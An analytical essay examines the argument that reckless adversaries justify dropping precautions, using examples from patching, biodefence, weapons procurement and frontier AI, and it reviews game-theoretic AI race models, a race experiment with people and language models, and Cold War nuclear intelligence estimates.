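# The argument that reckless adversaries leave no time for caution, and its record in cybersecurity, biodefence, weapons procurement and AI

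## The argument and the five claims it rests on

Tests, waiting periods and safety limits take time. People who want to drop one of them often argue that an enemy, a criminal or a competitor will not wait, so whoever keeps to the precaution will lose out. The argument is old in military affairs, and it also appears in computer security, biodefence and disputes over how to govern artificial intelligence.

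In its simplest form, the argument is that a precaution slows us down, our adversary does not observe it, and we should therefore drop it. This version is too broad, because it would justify dropping any precaution that takes time. People who use the argument seriously are defending a particular shortcut, meaning a test, delay, limit or safeguard that they would skip to move faster. They also rely on further premises that they usually leave unstated.

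### Four statements of the argument

A patch is a software update that closes a security flaw. Careful organisations test patches before installing them, because an update can break the systems it is meant to protect. In June 2026 CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, issued a directive on how quickly federal agencies must fix security flaws, and warned that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a patch is out. The limit for the most serious flaws is now three calendar days, according to Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, which still allows testing but leaves less time for it. Microsoft says in *The patch window is collapsing* that defenders used to have time to test a patch and plan its installation before attacks became widespread, and that this time is running out.

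In biodefence, the protection of a population against deliberately spread disease, the precaution is often medical. Doctors do not normally give healthy people a vaccine with rare but dangerous side effects against a disease that no longer circulates. In December 2002, President George W. Bush made an exception for many soldiers and some health workers when he announced a smallpox vaccination programme. His stated reason was that hostile governments might have the virus, though he said he had no information that an attack was imminent.

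Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (formerly titled Secretary of Defense), applied the argument to weapons procurement in a November 2025 speech (Rev, *Hegseth at National War College*). He told officials and contractors that America's adversaries were "moving fast" and that the Pentagon would therefore "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He preferred an 85% solution in soldiers' hands today to a perfect one "endlessly undergoing testing". An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, endorsed this trade-off and cited many commissions that had found the old system too slow. Other experts consulted by the Associated Press feared that the military would end up with systems that do not work as expected (PBS, *Hegseth delivers remarks at National War College*).

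The bluntest of the four statements concerns frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An aligned system reliably does what its makers and users intend. He wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement not in statute.

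### What each of them has to assume

Five claims have to hold before any of these statements justifies a shortcut.

- The threat claim is that the adversary is in fact pressing ahead, at about the pace supposed. Example: criminals will be using a newly published flaw within hours.
- The independence claim is that the adversary will press ahead whatever the careful side does. Example: a hostile government would build a weapon even if it knew that nobody else was building one.
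- The speed claim is that dropping this precaution gains time or protection that matters. Example: an aircraft that skips a year of trials is fit for combat a year sooner, instead of spending that year in repair.
- The cost claim is that the harm the shortcut risks is smaller than the harm it averts. Example: a vaccine's side effects will injure fewer people than an outbreak would, after allowing for how unlikely the outbreak is.
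- The alternatives claim is that no safer measure would give the same protection. Example: taking a vulnerable server offline until its patch has passed testing would not do.

Bush's smallpox decision rested on five claims: (1) hostile governments had the virus; (2) their plans did not depend on whether Americans were immune; (3) vaccinating before an attack would save lives that would be lost by waiting for the first cases; (4) the side effects were worth bearing; and (5) a stockpile of vaccine held ready was not an adequate substitute. Hegseth's case for the 85% weapon needs the same five: adversaries are as quick as he says, they would not ease off if the Pentagon tested more, the gain in time is real, a flawed weapon does less harm than a missing one, and there is no way to test faster. The AI strategy needs them too, with "imperfect alignment" in place of the missing 15%. So does the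 case for patching software quickly, where the time gained is measured in hours and the harm is broken servers.

Speakers spend most of their time on the threat claim, and in computer security they have some evidence for it. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported that organisations may have only hours to patch, in a month when Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws, a record. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI tools to uncover long-hidden flaws one after another, so that governments and companies will have to update quickly.

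People tend to assume the independence claim without noticing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reproduced a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases. If Britain built alone, it gained a defensive advantage; if Russia built alone, Britain was much worse off; if both built, each had spent a good deal of money to no effect. Building therefore looked better. The memorandum left out the case in which neither side built, which settled the answer in advance because nobody asked whether Russia's choice might depend on Britain's.

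Most criticism of the argument as applied to AI has so far targeted the speed and cost claims. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects three premises of the case for deregulation: that a lead won by cutting rules will last, that rules slow innovation badly, and that racing without safeguards leaves a country safer on balance. The first two make up the speed claim, and the third is the cost claim. Against the first premise, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A lead that disappears within a year or so is a poor reason to give up oversight permanently, but such a small gap also supports the threat claim.

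Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, challenge the cost claim. They argue that unreliable models inside military systems give an enemy something to exploit, so haste may create the disadvantage it was meant to prevent. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that American engineers worked out numerical limits on acceptable risk during the nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the wartime bomb, proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The parallel is weaker than they suggest, because Starr's ceiling applied to power stations and the race was in bombs, but it does show that a country in an arms race can still set itself explicit limits.

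The alternatives claim gets the least attention and is often the easiest to check. CISA's directive lets an agency fix a vulnerable system, disable it or take it off the internet, and the last two don't require installing an untested patch. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends automated regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken what worked before, so that defenders can install updates quickly and still test them. *The growing importance of testing before patch deployment*, from the trade publication teiss, favours staged rollout and warns that a badly tested update can do more immediate damage than the flaw it was meant to fix.

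### Attackers, rivals and the rules that bind only one side

The argument appeals to people because a rule constrains only those who obey it, so the more scrupulous a party is, the more it seems to lose. An air force that requires two years of trials delays only its own aircraft, and a voluntary limit on AI development holds back only the companies that accept it.

How well the independence claim holds depends on who the adversary is. An attacker is someone who tries to harm the party deciding on the precaution, such as a criminal hacker. A rival is someone building the same technology as that party. The claim needs little evidence when the adversary is an attacker, since a criminal does not slow down because a hospital is still testing its patches. It needs more when the adversary is a rival, who may be hurrying because the other side is. A rival's recklessness can also harm the rival itself,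 since a weapon fielded without trials may fail in use. Some dangers are shared hazards, which harm every party no matter who causes them, so a rival that understands them has its own reason to be careful.

Jervis made much the same distinction by comparing a state to a householder. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but a state that arms itself alarms other states, including those with no hostile intentions toward it.

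One government can play both parts. Abiri recounts that at the 2025 Paris AI summit, Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation and also said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and put it to military use. Such theft complicates the speed claim, because if a rival can copy what the careful side builds, a shortcut that speeds up the careful side also speeds up the rival.

### Different precautions need different evidence

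Testing is meant to find faults before they can hurt anyone. Delay only allows time, perhaps for an approval or for safety work to catch up. Secrecy keeps dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it, and a decision not to build keeps the dangerous thing from existing. Advocates of speed often treat these four kinds of caution as one. Hegseth complained that the Pentagon's process for setting weapons requirements often took more than 300 days to validate one document. If so, he had a good reason to shorten the paperwork, but that doesn't show whether flight trials are worth the time they take. Yet in the same speech he listed "excessive testing oversight" with accounting standards and reporting rules, and his AI strategy names test and evaluation as a "blocker" alongside hiring and contracting.

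The differences affect which of the five claims is likely to fail. Someone who skips a test can sometimes run it later, after the product is in use. Disclosed information cannot be made secret again, and disclosure informs attackers as well as defenders, so anyone making the speed claim has to show that the defenders gain more. Building something that nobody has yet built is the hardest step to defend on grounds of independence, because the decision to build may persuade the rival to start.

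### When firmness helps and when it inflames

Scholars of international politics call that last worry a security dilemma, a situation in which one side's defensive steps look threatening and prompt the other to arm. Jervis observed that Britain before the First World War wanted a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, and German planners could see this, whatever Britain intended.

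The dilemma can become a spiral, which Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines as any conflict process that reinforces itself, with each side's hostility provoking more from the other. Jervis contrasted spirals with the opposite danger in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, explains the difference. In the spiral model, a government punishes or threatens the other side, believing it will back down. The other side is frightened or offended and becomes more aggressive, the first government concludes that it was too mild, and two countries with small differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a government mistakenly makes a concession, which the other side reads as weakness. The other side then demands more and ignores a later warning that is meant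 seriously. The remedy is conciliation in the spiral model and firmness in the deterrence model, and applying either remedy to the other problem makes it worse.

Which model applies depends on the adversary. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because it is probing for weakness. Firmness also suits dealings with a strong state that makes illegitimate demands, particularly where each concession makes it better able to take more. Conciliation is safer with a government that wants little beyond what it has, and sometimes even with an aggressor that sincerely believes it is the injured party.

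Jervis was writing about threats and concessions, not safety tests. His analysis becomes relevant when skipping a test puts a weapon in the field sooner, because the other side sees the weapon and knows nothing about the test. The handout's psychological explanation of spirals fits this case closely. Governments tend to believe that circumstances forced them into their own aggressive moves, and they assume the other side knows this. Two governments can therefore both make the argument sincerely, each taking the other's shortcuts as proof of the threat claim.

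### Why restraint can be the worse choice

Spirals give reason to doubt the argument but are far from refuting it, and Jervis supplies much of the best case for it. For a state that prefers mutual restraint, he ranks both sides holding back as the best outcome and holding back alone as the worst, below even an all-out arms race. The other side's good intentions are not enough to rule out the worst outcome, because leaders change and no government can bind its successors. In the harsher game that theorists call the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would gain most by arming while the other holds back, and if they play only once, arming is the only rational move for either.

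A careful party in that position fails to prevent the danger, which now comes from someone who took less care. It also loses much of its influence over what happens next, because it has little to trade in negotiations over limits and no equivalent capability of its own to deter misuse. If the deterrence model is the right one, the party's restraint may even have encouraged the other side to go further. Anyone who foresees all this and still insists on the precaution should explain what it protects.

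The size of the potential loss varies greatly, and Jervis thought that fear of it did more than anything else to drive the security dilemma. A state can wait to see what the other side does before responding only if it could survive being cheated. The size of the loss therefore changes the break-even condition for a shortcut, the point at which the danger it removes equals the danger it adds. American advisers who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed that the country had enough margin of safety to withstand a Soviet lead, while those in favour held that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got it first.

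## Models of a race against a less careful rival

When two sides are building the same dangerous technology, a short formula can be used to find the point at which a shortcut by the careful side neither raises nor lowers the total risk of disaster. Let w be the careful side's chance of finishing first, d the risk of disaster if it does, and D the risk if the rival finishes first. If a disaster would harm both sides whoever caused it, the total risk is wd + (1 − w)D, or D − w(D − d).

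If the rival were certain to win, everybody would face a risk of D. The careful side reduces that risk by w(D − d) because it has some chance of finishing first with something safer. Haste increases this reduction by raising w but shrinks it by raising d. It lowers the total risk only if w(D − d) is larger with haste than with caution.

Suppose the rival is very reckless, with D at 50%. The careful side can keep its tests or drop them.

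| Choice | w | d | w(D − d) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 50% | 5% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Haste, and the rival's pace does not change | 80% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| Haste, and the rival speeds up too | 50% | 20% | 15% | 35% |

If the rival's pace does not change, total risk is 1.5 points lower with haste than with caution. If the rival speeds up in reply, the careful side quadruples its own risk without improving its position, and total risk is 7.5 points higher than under caution. If the rival also drops some of its own tests to keep up, total risk rises further, reaching 40% when D is 60%.

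Even in the favourable case, small changes in the figures can make haste the worse choice. Haste lowers the total risk only if it lifts w above 75%, the hasty side's own risk stays below about 22%, and the rival's risk, D, is above 45%, each with the other figures held fixed. Someone who believes D is 50% when it is 40% will choose haste and raise the total risk from 22.5% to 24%.

Each of the five claims corresponds to part of this arithmetic. The threat claim sets D and the rival's pace, and the speed claim is that haste raises w. The independence claim is the assumption that w stays at 80% after the rival sees the careful side hurrying. The cost claim is the inequality. The alternatives claim concerns other ways to lower the total, such as making the rival safer. If the careful side keeps its tests and shares its safety methods, and this lowers D to 40%, the total is 22.5%, which is lower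 than under haste even if haste raises w to 80%.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, built a spreadsheet model in which a player's safety work also makes its rival safer. The rival puts everything into speed and nothing into safety. Full safety would cut the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half the benefit of its safety work would pass to the rival. Unsafe AI carries a 7% chance of doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. On those figures the player should still go as slowly as possible, because making the rival half-safe is worth more than the chance of winning that the player gives up. Grace says that the models are probably not very good and that plausible changes to the inputs can reverse the answer.

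### Skill, safety and enmity

The formula takes w and d as given, whereas in a real race each side considers the others when deciding how careful to be. The study of AI races largely grew from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds, and failure means disaster.

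A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose every team's skill is public, and the best team leads the second by a margin Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety at s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. This is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, and it is very low when the rival is close (small Δ) and hated (large e).

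If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each settles on a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or on full safety if that figure is above 1. There is also an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own skill. With μ = 2, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | All skills public |
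|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and, more surprisingly, so does knowing how skilled the teams are. Teams without this knowledge can act only on their average chance of winning, while a leader who can see a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut safety. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's skill than for each to know only its own. And when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that took chances is less likely to win.

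Enmity also changes the break-even calculation, because it makes a lead more valuable, though no easier to get. Suppose the careful side considers a safe victory for the rival half as bad as a disaster. Losing the race is then 75% as bad as a disaster, instead of 50%, and haste that wins a lasting lead is better than caution by 9 points instead of 1.5. If the rival keeps pace, haste is still worse by the same 7.5 points.

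The parties can also reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner must give half the prize to causes that every firm values as highly as its own profits, the effective enmity halves, and the chance of disaster in the two-team race with public skills falls from 42% to 23%. Few firms would value charity that highly, and a second parameter allows for this. The promise binds no firm until every competitor has signed.

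### When rivals race and when they hold back

Each team makes a single decision in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in a race that lasts years, each side can watch the other and respond, which can make restraint stable.

A second example in Grace's essay starts with an ordinary arms race. Building uses up one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other, so each should build regardless of what the other does. The example then adds a chance that building by either side destroys everything both of them have. At 50%, each side does best by copying the other. Her payoffs imply that building is always the better choice when the chance of ruin is below 45%, and never when it is above 90%.

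*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written just after leaders of several AI companies had backed a joint slowdown, finds three similar regions in a much fuller model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from zero to a top speed of one. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a constant rate g, which is less than one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that ends all profits permanently, and the risk grows, or at least never shrinks, as the firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because the technology stays dangerous until safety catches up.

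A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. The economists compare racing, in which both firms always advance at full speed, with pacing, in which a leader may wait for the follower and the two then advance together no faster than safety does. Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of the danger firms run by racing away from the threshold.

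- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Either one would break away from joint pacing, because the extra profit outweighs the danger to it.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, the firms may do either. Both patterns are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. More patient firms also find restraint easier. Firms that start with safety far behind may keep racing, because they would give up too much by waiting for it to catch up.

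The independence claim matters most in the middle region. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which one firm has a small lead and slows down to let the other catch up. If the other then paces as well, both are safe from then on and better off than in a race. If the other keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 had it raced from the start. The technology and the danger are the same in both versions. A firm that assumes its rival is reckless will therefore race, which is the better choice if the assumption is true, and will give the rival the same reason to race. In the high region, the argument fails even if the independence claim is true, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

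Hidden progress makes restraint harder. In one version of the model, a firm's capabilities become visible only when it deploys them. A firm that cheats can then race undetected for the length of the delay and build a lead that its rival never closes. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, provided the hazard also stays below the upper cutoff however far the firms get ahead of safety. In the high region, it survives any delay. The economists conclude that firms could benefit from committing to show their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

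That seems to contradict the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the effect depends on how firms can use the information. Teams that choose once can use news of a close rival only to cut their own safety. Firms that choose continually can also use it to detect cheating and respond, and the prospect of being caught deters cheating.

Visibility is still not enough if the parties distrust each other enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that each suspect the other may be a type that never stops. It assumes that each firm would rather stop if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are reasonable. With intermediate trust they may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust the chance that two reasonable firms race forever becomes very small. Faster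 detection can do harm at intermediate trust, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. In this model, a false claim about a threat has the same result as a true one if both sides believe it.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much bleaker conclusion about shared hazards. If a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, that harm appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying now and waiting, so it cancels out and only the prize matters. A bigger potential catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the race, but it does widen what Tan calls the "suicide region", where the players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In the notation above, this resembles the case d = D, where the total risk is D whoever finishes first.

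The disagreement comes mostly from different premises about how a rival responds to restraint. Tan starts with a race already under way and treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, so a player that waits still risks the same disaster and also gives up the prize. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm's restraint affect the other's. Anyone who cites Tan's result for the argument has therefore already assumed the independence claim. The result is still a fair warning that fear of a common disaster will not restrain anyone who believes the other side will cause it anyway. Tan's remedies are liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system and a rule for sharing the prize.

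### One calibrated scenario

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Moving faster leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability.

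| | Racing | Common rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power on capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | about 6% |

The common rule is the research share that would be best for the three companies together. Companies acting separately don't choose it, because each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, while 0.25 points is enough under the common rule. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 of the 8.3 points, and another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The other 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership, in which a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by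 2.5.

These figures describe an assumed scenario, and the racing column consists mostly of inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the reward for arriving early at whatever level would make them choose that share. The 69 months and the 6% follow from those assumptions and several others about how safety knowledge accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no reward for arriving early would make companies race as assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

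A research share of 0.06% is also nearly a complete halt, which would be very hard to agree on or enforce. If the companies accept a delay of at most twelve months, the best common rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The case most relevant to the argument is that of one company holding back alone. When a single company slows to 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point reduction is only 27% of what the common rule would achieve, but it comes from a step that is useless or worse according to the argument. The result depends on the size of the prize, because with a smaller prize the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. It depends even more on the three companies being equally dangerous at any given speed, so that the world loses nothing when a careful one falls behind.

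Requiring more safety work is much less effective without a limit on speed. When all three companies in the model must raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe is still 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

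### How people played the race

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability that rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

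Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. People played almost identically in the 60% and 90% groups. A third group, which the researchers added later with a maximum of 10%, differed modestly from both.

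They then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe after their rival had done so. There were also signs that players who had fallen behind took more risks and players in the lead took fewer. This second pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests, as it is statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the main analysis. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, both patterns fall just short of significance. Both still need to be tested in another experiment.

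If the first finding holds up, one side's shortcuts prompt the other's, which counts against the independence claim. The experiment cannot show how people treat a shared hazard, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it and a reckless winner did not harm the loser.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models compared ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and they differed in how they responded to risk, rivals and their position in the race. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves did not match people's. In a check of whether a model could follow the game at all, a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a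 move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. Simulated players of this kind are a poor guide to what company heads or governments would do.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models leave out the less careful rival that the argument is about. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh, Gan and Tan are alike, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues differ only in skill. Such models are useful for showing how competition makes everybody less careful, but we can learn little from them about how much the world gains when the more careful side wins. The argument depends on that gain, D − d.

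The models also assume that precautions slow development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit, and in the experiment the unsafe move is always the faster one. No model allows for an aircraft that skips its trials and then loses the time it gained to repairs, or for a test that catches a fault early and saves a year. If some precautions cause no overall delay, the dilemma is smaller than the equations suggest. The models also leave out copying, which would keep w near 50% however much the careful side hurried.

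The firms count only their own losses, so a hazard in the low region, where firms can only race, is low relative to their profits, and the public might find it intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about the harm to society. A regulator would set a different threshold for a low hazard, but none of these models includes a government that can impose a limit and check that firms keep to it.

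None of these models describes an attacker either. A criminal who exploits a software flaw is not trying to finish anything first and doesn't share in the damage, so enmity, pacing and mutual restraint have no equivalent in that case. The break-even calculation still works if w is redefined as the chance that the defence is in place before the attack.

Finally, the players in these models know far more than real decision-makers do. Even the firms that distrust each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model start from a definite probability that the rival will never stop, and they know how dangerous the technology is at each stage. A government considering a crash programme has to estimate how far the enemy has got, often from fragments of intelligence, and guess how the enemy will react.

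## How well governments judged enemy nuclear and missile programmes

Governments have had to judge an enemy's progress on nuclear weapons and missiles many times. In several cases historians now know how far the enemy had really got, so the claims about the threat can be checked. Caution in these cases usually meant choosing not to build a weapon or waiting for better evidence before acting, and rarely meant a safety test.

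### The German bomb

Allied scientists had good reasons to fear that Germany was ahead of them, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. One was that the experiments that revealed nuclear fission took place there, in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which said that extremely powerful uranium bombs might be possible. The two men had little evidence that Germany was trying to build one. They knew that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments.

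The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. By the end of 1941, German scientists had got about as far as their British and American counterparts, as the historian Mark Walker found in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990). A 150-page report then urged the German army's weapons office to expand the work to an industrial scale. The office refused because a bomb was a distant prospect, the war was going badly and some materials were scarce, and nobody reversed that decision. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) dates the decision to June 1942, when the physicists met the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Walker traces that version to the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who took part in the meeting, and puts the real decision more than half a year earlier. Germany therefore gave up on a wartime bomb at about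 the time the American crash programme, the Manhattan Project, was starting.

American leaders took almost three years to find this out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, took charge of atomic intelligence in 1943, and Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe. Two Italian physicists told American officials that a German bomb would probably have taken at least a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum. The proof came from papers that the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read in Strasbourg in November 1944. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in any reasonable time", according to HistoryNet.

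The British may have known sooner. According to a 1994 article from the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that no German bomb was coming, did little to alert the Americans, and were not believed when they tried. The article is not a strong source, because it also claims that German scientists deliberately held back, which Walker rejects as unsupported by the documents.

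Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project so that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. When he heard in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In his memoir *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls why other scientists stayed. Most often they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

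Rotblat's story may be a little too simple. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the British eased him out. Groves was uneasy about the foreigners in the British team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. In a comment on the same article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris adds that Groves tried to limit news of the German failure in order to keep the scientists working.

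By then the bomb's purpose had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to striking Japan first, as Wellerstein explains in a passage quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still considers that the scientists were right to press for a crash programme in 1942, given how little they knew, and that seems fair. The threat claim was plausible when the work began but false for most of the project, and learning the truth made almost no difference to the work. The Bulletin adds that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without stealing American secrets.

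### The Soviet bomb

American scientists admired German physics and thought little of Soviet physics. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, Vincent Houghton (2013) argues that these opinions raised American estimates of the German nuclear programme and lowered estimates of the Soviet one. Fear of the Germans led Washington to give Groves a powerful, centralised intelligence service. After the war, officials assumed that the Russians would need many years to build a bomb and let the service fall apart.

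*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces US intelligence forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. In October 1946 analysts expected it between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it would come before 1953. In July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts gave mid-1953 again three weeks after the test, just before President Truman announced it.

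The forecast relied on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and pre-war surveys suggested that the Russians had little of their own. The CIA also had a well-placed source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. He reported that 30 tons of very pure calcium were being shipped to the Soviet Union each month. American industry made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year, and the only plausible use for such quantities was making uranium metal. That was enough calcium to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noticed that this was far more than the known ore could support, but they trusted the ore figures over the estimate based on calcium.

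An older, cruder guess was much more accurate. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists thought the Russians would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. They took four years and six weeks from the first American test, as the weapons physicist Herbert York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), but by then many officials had forgotten the estimate or had never heard of it.

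This error encouraged complacency instead of haste. Officials who believed they had time saw no urgent need to improve their intelligence, and the poor intelligence reinforced their belief. Even after the test, Houghton finds, many Americans preferred explanations that gave Soviet scientists little credit, such as that the Russians had taken shortcuts. Eugene Rabinowitch, co-founder of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggested that they had probably used slave labour for the dangerous jobs and so avoided costly safety installations. The strategist Bernard Brodie also thought that they might have left out safeguards. Both men were guessing that recklessness explained a speed they had failed to predict.

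### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test started a secret debate in Washington over the hydrogen bomb, which physicists expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Eight of them met in October 1949 under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and none endorsed such an effort.

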